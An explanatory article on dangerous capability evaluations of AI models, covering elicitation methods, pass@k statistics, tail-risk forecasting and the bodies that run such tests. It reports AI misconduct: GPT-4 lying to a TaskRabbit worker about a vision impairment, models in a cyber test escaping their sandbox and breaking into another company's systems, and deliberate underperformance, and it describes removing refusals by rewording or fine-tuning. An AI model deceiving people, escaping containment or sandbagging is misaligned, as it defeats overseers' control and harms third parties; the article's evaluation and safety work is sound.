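# Dangerous capability evaluations: measuring the most an AI system can do

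## What is a dangerous capability evaluation?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could perform a seriously harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network or helping to make a biological weapon, if someone drew out its best performance. AI developers, government institutes, nonprofits and other private firms run these tests on the most advanced models, often before release. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards. Nearly all the tests are of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to continue a piece of writing, and that can now also write code, operate a computer and work through long tasks in steps.

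Evaluators want to know the most a system can do, because an attacker can try many times and keep the best result. They cannot observe that maximum directly. Passing a test establishes a minimum for the system's ability, but a system that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or a longer attempt.

### Basic terms

A model's capability is what it can do when it or its user tries, while its propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divided the testing of AI for large-scale harm into dangerous capability evaluations and "alignment evaluations", which measure propensity. Either property can occur without the other. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that a model may obediently help a criminal, or may break rules in an effort to be useful. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures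 propensity in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself).

Shevlane and colleagues propose a pessimistic rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself. The line between capability and propensity (what a model tends to do) is not sharp, and Joshua Clymer says in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* that he does not know how to draw it precisely. For example, a model that refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) has shown a propensity, but the tester still does not know whether it could have written one. Evaluators therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

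A model is the trained network, while a system is the model together with its tools, filters and other software. Tools can make a system much more capable than the model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a tester who connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database, a web search, a synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals that a buyer could order. Filters on a model's output make the system less dangerous than the model alone. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing with and without such additions.

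A scaffold, or harness, is software that lets a model act in steps. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used a scaffold to test whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Their scaffold first sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of permitted actions. The model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats while a human overseer watches. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with scaffolds, prompts, repeated attempts or further training.

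A proxy task is a safe, measurable task that evaluators use in place of the harmful one. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

### The four steps

Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a process that produces a numerical upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. He divides this process into four steps. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would enable a small criminal group with ordinary computer skills to take over company networks.

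1. *Specify a risk metric.* The developer chooses the quantity that matters in the world, here the number of company networks that the group could seize in a month with the model's help. A metric can also be a plain yes or no.
2. *Construct a proxy task.* Nobody can let the model loose on real companies, so the developer builds an imitation network on isolated machines, with a route in ten stages from one employee's laptop to the server that controls every account. The score is the number of stages completed. A proxy may resemble the real task or contain easier parts of it; this one has no security staff watching.
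3. *Elicit capabilities.* Skilled testers take the criminals' place. They use a helpful-only model, give it hacking tools and a generous budget of computation, and run the attack repeatedly, improving the scaffold whenever the model stumbles on something they can fix.
4. *Extrapolate.* Suppose the best attempt reaches stage four. The developer argues that real networks have defenders, that the criminals are less skilled than the testers, and that the number of seized networks would therefore stay near zero.

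The fourth step is an argument whose premises come from the first three. If the testers elicited poorly, the model could have gone past stage four. If the imitation network was harder to break into than the average small firm's, the estimate is too low even with perfect elicitation. Even completing all ten stages would not settle the metric, because the proxy left out the defenders. Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". He also mostly analyzes deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because better scaffolds may appear after the test. When conditions change, he proposes repeating the evaluation.

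Developers choose how much of the route to harm the proxy should cover, and covering more takes more resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry report on emerging practice, describes the least resource-intensive approach as comparing a new model with one that its developer has already judged safe enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes such a comparison, placing the model's overall capability no higher than that of Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released. A "bottleneck" assessment tests for one skill that experts think attackers lack, such as the ability to follow a laboratory protocol. A "threat simulation" runs through a substantial part of the attack, as the imitation network does.

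### Domains and kinds of test

Question sets have been used longest in biology and chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum names two in common use, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which covers knowledge that malicious actors might want, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research. A newer set, DualChem, comes from Scale AI and a US government testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry with both good and bad uses, and the roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally right about half the time, with the best near 67%. Scale keeps the data private so that models cannot be trained on the questions.

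Question sets are quick to run, but they measure knowledge on paper. Researchers also run human trials that measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the AI system than without it. CSIS describes one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants working in a laboratory, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work. That result may not hold for newer models.

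In cybersecurity, the typical test uses a simulated network like the one in the example above. Evaluators measure how far the model gets, from first entry to control of the whole network. Cybercrime is relatively easy to simulate because the real activity also takes place on computers.

Tests of autonomy use agent tasks, in which the model gets a computer, a goal and a scaffold, and works without human help. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that METR, a nonprofit that specialises in this domain, tested a simple agent built on GPT-4o on 86 such tasks in 31 families. The tasks covered software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use, and METR compared the agent's scores with those of people working under different time limits. METR's *Resources* describe a suite whose hardest tasks take an experienced human a week. METR acknowledges there that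 these tasks measure general professional ability more than any specific route to harm.

AI research is a separate concern because a model that can do it might speed up the development of even more dangerous models. Evaluators also test this ability with agent tasks, such as machine-learning engineering problems that human experts have attempted. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, it considered both automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself outside its developer's control. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes, and judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement on its predecessors.

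Persuasion tests need a target for the model to persuade. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures how much a dialogue shifts the opinions of humans or other models. Google DeepMind had earlier built a game, "Make-me-say", in which the model must get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

### How it differs from an ordinary benchmark

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. A dangerous capability evaluation can use the same questions, but the tester runs them differently and infers something different from the score.

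| | Ordinary benchmark | Dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare models on a skill | Find out whether a model could enable a specified harm |
| Setup | The same prompt and tools for every model | Whatever prompts, tools or extra training bring out the best performance |
| Refusals | Usually count as failures | Testers remove them or score them separately |
| Attempts | One, or a few to average out chance | Many, where a single success would be enough |
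| Statistic | Average score | Best result, or the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) |
| Cost of a score that is too low | Users overlook a good model | A dangerous model goes out without adequate safeguards |
| Cost of a score that is too high | Users pay for a mediocre model | The developer delays or restricts a harmless model |

In practice, evaluations don't always follow the distinctions in the table. Many capability evaluations still report averages, and METR's figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refers to a 50% success rate, which is far from the model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum treats ordinary benchmarks as a legitimate first screen, because a model that consistently does worse than one already judged safe may not need closer evaluation.

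### Origins, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe it before release. One team, ARC Evals at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. It also tested the model on separate tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack on a chosen person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

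In a famous episode, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The exchange is weak evidence of autonomy. METR, as the team is now called, explains that humans helped the agent to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also finds "heavy human scaffolding" in the full technical report. In the later work by Kinniment and colleagues, humans altered the agent's behaviour only to get past refusals.

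ARC concluded that the GPT-4 versions it tested were ineffective at autonomous replication. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) and did not test the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and testing the final version. Other testers found that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but did poorly at building exploits for them.

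Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues from AI companies, universities and research institutes proposed a general programme for the new practice. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation. They argued that developers should test for these before, during and after training, and let outsiders test too. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tried out tests of persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning on the company's Gemini 1.0 models, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

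These findings no longer hold for later models, most clearly in cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment and, as CSIS recounts, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this, because a developer's staff know how the model works and can access parts of it that outsiders cannot. They also wanted independent auditors, since a developer has a stake in the result.

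METR has tested models since March 2023, sometimes with the developer's cooperation and sometimes without it, as with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies supply access and computing credit. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's own harness. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval of the published summary. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. Access sometimes extends beyond the model, as when METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

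In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department called CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI, tests AI models for the government. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. The Decoder reports that the centre had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It also reports that developers supply versions with reduced safeguards and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but it has not released the text, according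 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The US centre's budget is 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI has agreements with developers to test some of their models before release, and it publishes findings that cover several companies. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

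Private firms work for both developers and governments. Scale AI built DualChem with the US centre. Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, runs confidential evaluations for AI developers. In December 2026, it announced a public tracker with 17 benchmarks, including tests of chemical and biological capability. The company says it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over them.

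## Why is average performance not enough for judging safety?

An average score estimates how often a model succeeds with the prompts and tools the tester happened to use. That is roughly what a company needs to know before buying a coding assistant. It is the wrong measure for judging whether a criminal could use the model to break into a hospital's network, because the criminal needs to succeed only once.

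### Why attackers can beat the average

A change of method, such as rewording a request, can greatly change the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without tricks meant to defeat safeguards. They then estimated how often small language models would answer each version harmfully. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but the most effective wording raised the chance to 19%.

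Repeating a request has a similar effect. When Angell and colleagues sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For another model, Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These experiments mostly measured the models' propensity to answer, and an AI judge graded the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, even rare grading errors could account for part of the increase.

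Testers also make far fewer attempts than users. Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

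A failed attempt by testers is weak evidence of safety. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that a bad actor may put in much more effort than a developer's own staff. To compensate, they propose giving testers of a model's safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

Underestimating what a model can do may also cause more harm than overestimating it. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 times as much damage as needlessly restricting a harmless one. To minimise expected damage, a developer should then restrict the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. The argument is weaker if the ratio is smaller, and restrictions do some harm because they also keep the model from people who would use it to find and repair security flaws. But as long as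 underestimates do more harm, the developer needs to know what the model could do at its best.

### A definition of maximum capability

A model's maximum capability is the highest expected score over all elicitation methods available within a stated budget. In symbols:

C(B) = the maximum of E[S(m)] over every method m that costs no more than B

Here S(m) is the model's score on a set of tasks when someone uses method m, and E[S(m)] is the average score that method would get over infinitely many repetitions. A method includes the prompt, the scaffold, any further training, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among the results. The budget B covers money, time, skill and computation, including the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model may produce. A larger budget allows every method that a smaller one does, so C(B) never falls as B grows.

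Suppose a system scores 12% with a plain prompt, 31% with tools, and 44% with both tools and further training. The maximum is at least 44%, because a method within the budget reached that score. It could be 60% if there is a better method that nobody has tried, so any one method's score is only a lower bound on the maximum. The average of the three scores, 29%, is of little use because an attacker who knew all three methods would use the best one.

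Strictly, the floor on a system's capability is the expected score, and a measured score can be higher by luck. This is most likely when testers try many methods on a few tasks and report the highest result. They can correct for this luck by running the highest-scoring method again on new tasks.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats safety evaluation results as a lower bound on risk. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a statistical model of how far the estimated level of danger falls below the true level. The model places all dangers on a single severity scale, assumes that an AI system never passes a test above its true level, and uses the highest level that any test detects as the estimate.

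In the model, how far the estimate falls below the system's true level depends on how well the tests cover the part of the scale just below that level. Suppose the true level is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the tests detect dangers at an even rate of two per point on the scale, the estimate is too low by half a point on average. If they detect one for every two points, it is too low by about 1.8 points on average. The error can therefore grow as AI systems improve, if testers have few tests for the more severe dangers. The model leaves out false alarms, which real tests also produce.

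### The mathematics of repeated attempts

Repetition is the easiest elicitation method to analyse. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt would look nearly harmless on an average score. But its chance of succeeding at least once is about 18% in 10 attempts, just over 50% in 35, and about 87% in 100.

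The same formula applies to rare accidents in a large service. Angell and colleagues describe a service that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

Testers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. If they put the observed success rate into the formula, the estimate will be too low on average, because an unlucky sample lowers the result more than an equally lucky one raises it. The standard estimator, which *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) credits to Chen and others (2021), avoids this by calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. For example, if 2 of 10 runs succeed, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no success. The estimate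 of pass@5 is therefore 78%, while the formula with p = 20% would give 67%.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no estimate of pass@k from fewer than k runs can be right on average for every value of p. Testers who want to know what 10,000 attempts would achieve must make 10,000 attempts at each task or extrapolate.

### Two models with the same average

Two models can both average a 10% success rate on 100 tasks in different ways. An erratic model has a 10% chance of success on every task, while a specialist always solves 10 tasks and never solves the other 90.

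| Attempts per task | Share solved by the erratic model | Share solved by the specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |

An attacker who can make 50 attempts could do almost any of the tasks with the erratic model. The specialist is more dangerous if the attacker needs one of its 10 tasks, because it will succeed the first time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) makes the same criticism of averages, arguing that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The paper proposes measuring consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the probability of success on each task. The erratic model scores 0.64 and the specialist scores 1.

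Real models fall somewhere in between. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46% of runs. It never solved 77 of the tasks and solved 44 every time, whereas a model with a 46% chance on every task would almost certainly have solved all of them at least once. The ranking of models also depended on the statistic. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once (94%), but its estimated rate of succeeding in all 20 runs was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated rate of succeeding in all 20, at 48%. These are harmless office tasks, and the proportions could differ for dangerous ones.

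*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that when tasks differ in difficulty, pass@k also rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts from the average success rate. The erratic model needs only about 22 more attempts per task to cut the share of unsolved tasks by a factor of ten. With a wide spread of difficulty, the unsolved share might instead shrink with the square root of the number of attempts, so 100 attempts would leave 10% of the tasks unsolved and it would take 10,000 to reach 1%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) similarly concludes that forecasts based on average difficulty overestimate how much repeated security testing will find.

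If p is zero for a task, more attempts do not help. But p depends on both the model and the method, so a better scaffold or further training might still make the task possible.

### When the formula applies

Using pass@k to describe an attacker assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success and tolerate failures.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the same misunderstanding ruins all of them, a hundred attempts are hardly more likely to succeed than one, and the formula overstates the danger. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who reads the error messages and changes the approach after each failure may become more likely to succeed.

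Success is easier to recognise in some crimes than in others. A hacker can tell at once whether a stolen password works, but someone who has asked a model for 100 laboratory protocols may have a correct one and be unable to identify it without trying them in a laboratory. For that person, the chance that the chosen protocol is correct matters much more than the chance that at least one of the 100 is correct.

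An attacker can tolerate failures that use few resources and go unnoticed. Someone who runs a model on his own computer against a copy of some software can fail thousands of times in private, but a single failure on a live network may alert the defenders.

### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

The formula describes many attempts at one task. In deployment, users also send many different queries, and much of the risk may come from a few of them. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to use a test of, for example, 900 queries to predict how dangerous the worst of 90,000 will be.

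They start from the observation that a query to which the model gave a harmless answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scores at least that high.
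4. Fit a straight line to the relationship between the scores and the logarithm of these shares.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries. For a deployment with n queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel type, which makes the line in step 4 nearly straight among the highest scores.

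Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10^−4. Making the queries ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line is straight, each further factor of ten shrinks the exponent by a third of its current size. One query in 10,000 should then have a probability of at least 10^−2.67, about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should have at least 10^−1.78, about 1.7%. Even if the test set contained no harmful answers, the developer would be warned that the worst queries in a large deployment will elicit them fairly often.

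Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances or techniques. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

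The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate would give the developer a false sense of security. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. Calculating this takes little computation, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, and Angell and colleagues criticise the method for relying on such proxies. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated the model had given the information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

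The forecasts have a limited range, since the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and real ones can be far larger. The method also requires the test queries to come from the same source as the deployment queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail on real users' prompts. They took toxic prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the actual value for 2,050 others.

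They trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be worst in deployment. If a dangerous kind of prompt is so rare that the test contains none, the line describes only the other kinds. It also leaves out any trick for getting past safeguards that is invented after the test. The forecast therefore accounts for more queries but not for better methods, so an attacker could still exceed it.

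### When reliability matters more

The case for looking at the best result is weakest when a failed attempt can prevent further attempts. Suppose an intruder succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the defenders notice one failed attempt in ten and shut him out. His chance of getting in before being shut out is only 17%, however many times he is willing to try. If he succeeded in 50% of attempts, it would be 91%. A test that reported only pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, would report 87% for the intruder who succeeds in 2% of attempts, which greatly exaggerates the danger.

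An unreliable model is also more likely to fail at long tasks. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and each has a 90% chance, the whole task succeeds only about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). To succeed 90% of the time, the model would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

Researchers write pass^k for the probability that all of k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is p^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this measure for agents that work without supervision, and gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. The agent has a 97% chance of getting at least one of three bookings right, but an airline would care about its chance of getting all three right, which is only 34%.

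In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded in May 2026 to METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could complete software tasks that take people 16 hours, with a 50% success rate. Marcus calls the 50% level arbitrary and notes that performance is much lower when METR requires 80%. There were no data for 95% or 99% success rates. He writes that a graph with a 50% bar "does not address reliable performance".

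This is a strong objection to the claim that such a model could take over a software engineer's job, but it is much less reassuring about misuse. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who can recognise success and repeat the task cheaply has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. He could also make use of a model that succeeds 5% of the time, so the 50% bar is too strict in his case.

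The same goes for the ten-step task. If the model can notice when a step fails and can try each step up to three times, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole task 99% of the time. This depends on whether mistakes can be undone. A program that fails to run does no harm to the rest of the task, but a contaminated cell culture or an alarm on the target's network may end it.

Even researchers who emphasise reliability do not want to judge safety by an average. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They left safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise score well.

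### Which statistic suits which threat

The choice depends mainly on what happens to the attacker after a failure.

| Threat | Consequence of a failed attempt | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a private copy of a program for security flaws | Almost none, and the attacker can check each result | pass@k, with k set by the attacker's budget |
| Breaking into a monitored network | The defenders may notice | Probability of success before detection |
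| Following a weapons protocol that the attacker cannot check | Lost time and materials | Probability that the protocol he chooses is correct |
| A model acting alone on a long task with no chance to correct mistakes | The whole task fails | Probability that every step succeeds |
| A public chatbot giving out dangerous information | Almost none, and users send billions of queries | Forecast of the worst query, or of at least one harmful answer |

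Each of these statistics describes a particular method, so testers still have to look for better methods. They also have to consider whether an attacker can reduce the consequences of failure. A criminal group might build a replica of its target's network, fail there hundreds of times without alerting anyone, and then use the attack that worked. For that group, pass@k on the replica would be more informative than the success rate of a first attempt on the real network.

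## How do evaluators find the best a model can do?

Evaluators look for a model's maximum capability largely by trial and error. They start with a simple setup, find out why the model fails, change the setup and try again. They then measure the model's performance with the final setup on tasks they didn't use to develop it.

Two public guides describe this process, which is called elicitation. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) was written with tests of autonomy in mind. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) summarises a checklist for the institute's own research teams. METR calls its recommendations reasoned guesses, and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them. UK AISI regards elicitation as partly a craft, and warns that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

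### Removing refusals and setting a baseline

Testers begin with a helpful-only model if the developer will supply one, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of recommendations for AI companies, recommends giving outside evaluators at least such a model, without the safeguards that normally run alongside it. Testers who have only the public version can reword their requests or try to train the refusals away, which METR expects to take only a little fine-tuning.

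Models sometimes refuse tasks for reasons unrelated to ethics. METR's examples include models wrongly claiming they can't use the internet, doing part of a task and suggesting someone else finish it, and deciding that a hard task must contain a mistake.

The testers then measure a baseline, the model's score with a simple setup, so they can tell whether later changes help. UK AISI's checklist for researchers also includes choosing a type of analysis and running a small pilot study.

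A baseline can vary for reasons that have little to do with the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, points out in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that companies hosting the same model may run it with different limits on text length or with less precise arithmetic, which changes its capabilities. Answers also vary between runs even when testers turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. METR suggests comparing a new model with its predecessors. If it is noticeably worse at following instructions or using tools, the setup needs more work.

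### Improving the prompt, tools and scaffold

Testers then rewrite the prompt. They remove ambiguities, ask for answers in a format that suits the model, add solved examples, or tell the model to reason step by step. They can do this by hand or have another model propose new wordings. The International Network advises testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the final test was fair.

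Evaluators next give the model tools and a scaffold. At a minimum, METR wants the model to be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output. It also wants the scaffold to manage tasks whose records are too long for the model to take in at once. UK AISI lists more elaborate arrangements, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work or debate the answer.

In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, showed how much such changes can matter. They repeated part of CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that Meta had released earlier that year. In the "buffer overflow" tests, a model reads a small program's code and must write an input that overruns the memory reserved for it, which makes the program print a score it could not otherwise reach. GPT-4 Turbo had averaged 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Meta's researchers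 had concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Meta's prompt had asked for the answer alone. The model could not write out any reasoning or run the program to see what happened. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that changed several things at once:

- The model could reason at length and take up to 16 steps.
- It could look up parts of the code, run Python scripts for calculations, and watch the program in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows what is in its memory.
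- The scaffold checked automatically whether an answer worked.
- The model could make up to 20 separate attempts, and the best one counted.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
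| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Glazunov and Brand reran the test with Meta's prompt themselves, which is why GPT-4 Turbo starts at 0.02 here. More attempts alone raised its score to 0.20, and all of that came from half marks, which a model could get by happening to write an input of the right length. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt and solved everything within ten.

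GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models find it hard to use so many tools correctly in one attempt. They also noticed that the prompt never mentioned the need to exploit a security flaw. When they added one sentence about this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

Glazunov and Brand tried two kinds of test, and the buffer overflow tests gave the more favourable results. In the other kind, the model had to make a program crash. For these tests, they added software that detects memory errors more reliably and removed an unintended easy solution from some of the tasks. In one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.26 with Meta's prompt and 0.32 with Naptime, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime, falling from 0.27 to 0.22. The benefit appeared mainly over 20 attempts, where Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.32 to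 0.55 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.32 to 0.58.

### Selecting answers and training further

Testers can also have the model produce several answers and select one. If an automatic check exists, as in Naptime, they keep any answer that passes. Otherwise they can take the most common answer or have another model rate the candidates. They should select only by methods an attacker could use, which rules out an answer key. A larger computing budget often raises scores too (see the next section).

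Fine-tuning changes the model itself. METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and working independently towards a goal. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* also recommends training on tasks similar to those in the test, but treats this as a bonus. The training tasks must differ from the test tasks, or the model may memorise the solutions. Fine-tuning can also help against a model that underperforms on purpose, as a later section explains.

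Outside evaluators often cannot do much of this because they lack access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). METR thought someone with the weights, or with a more flexible fine-tuning service, could probably improve agents significantly more than it had.

### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

Testers can't learn what to fix from a score alone, so they read transcripts, which record everything the model wrote and did. METR sorts the causes of failure into three categories by how easily more elicitation would remove them.

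| Category | Examples | What the testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses; the model submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left | Fix every case, including those that first appear in the final test |
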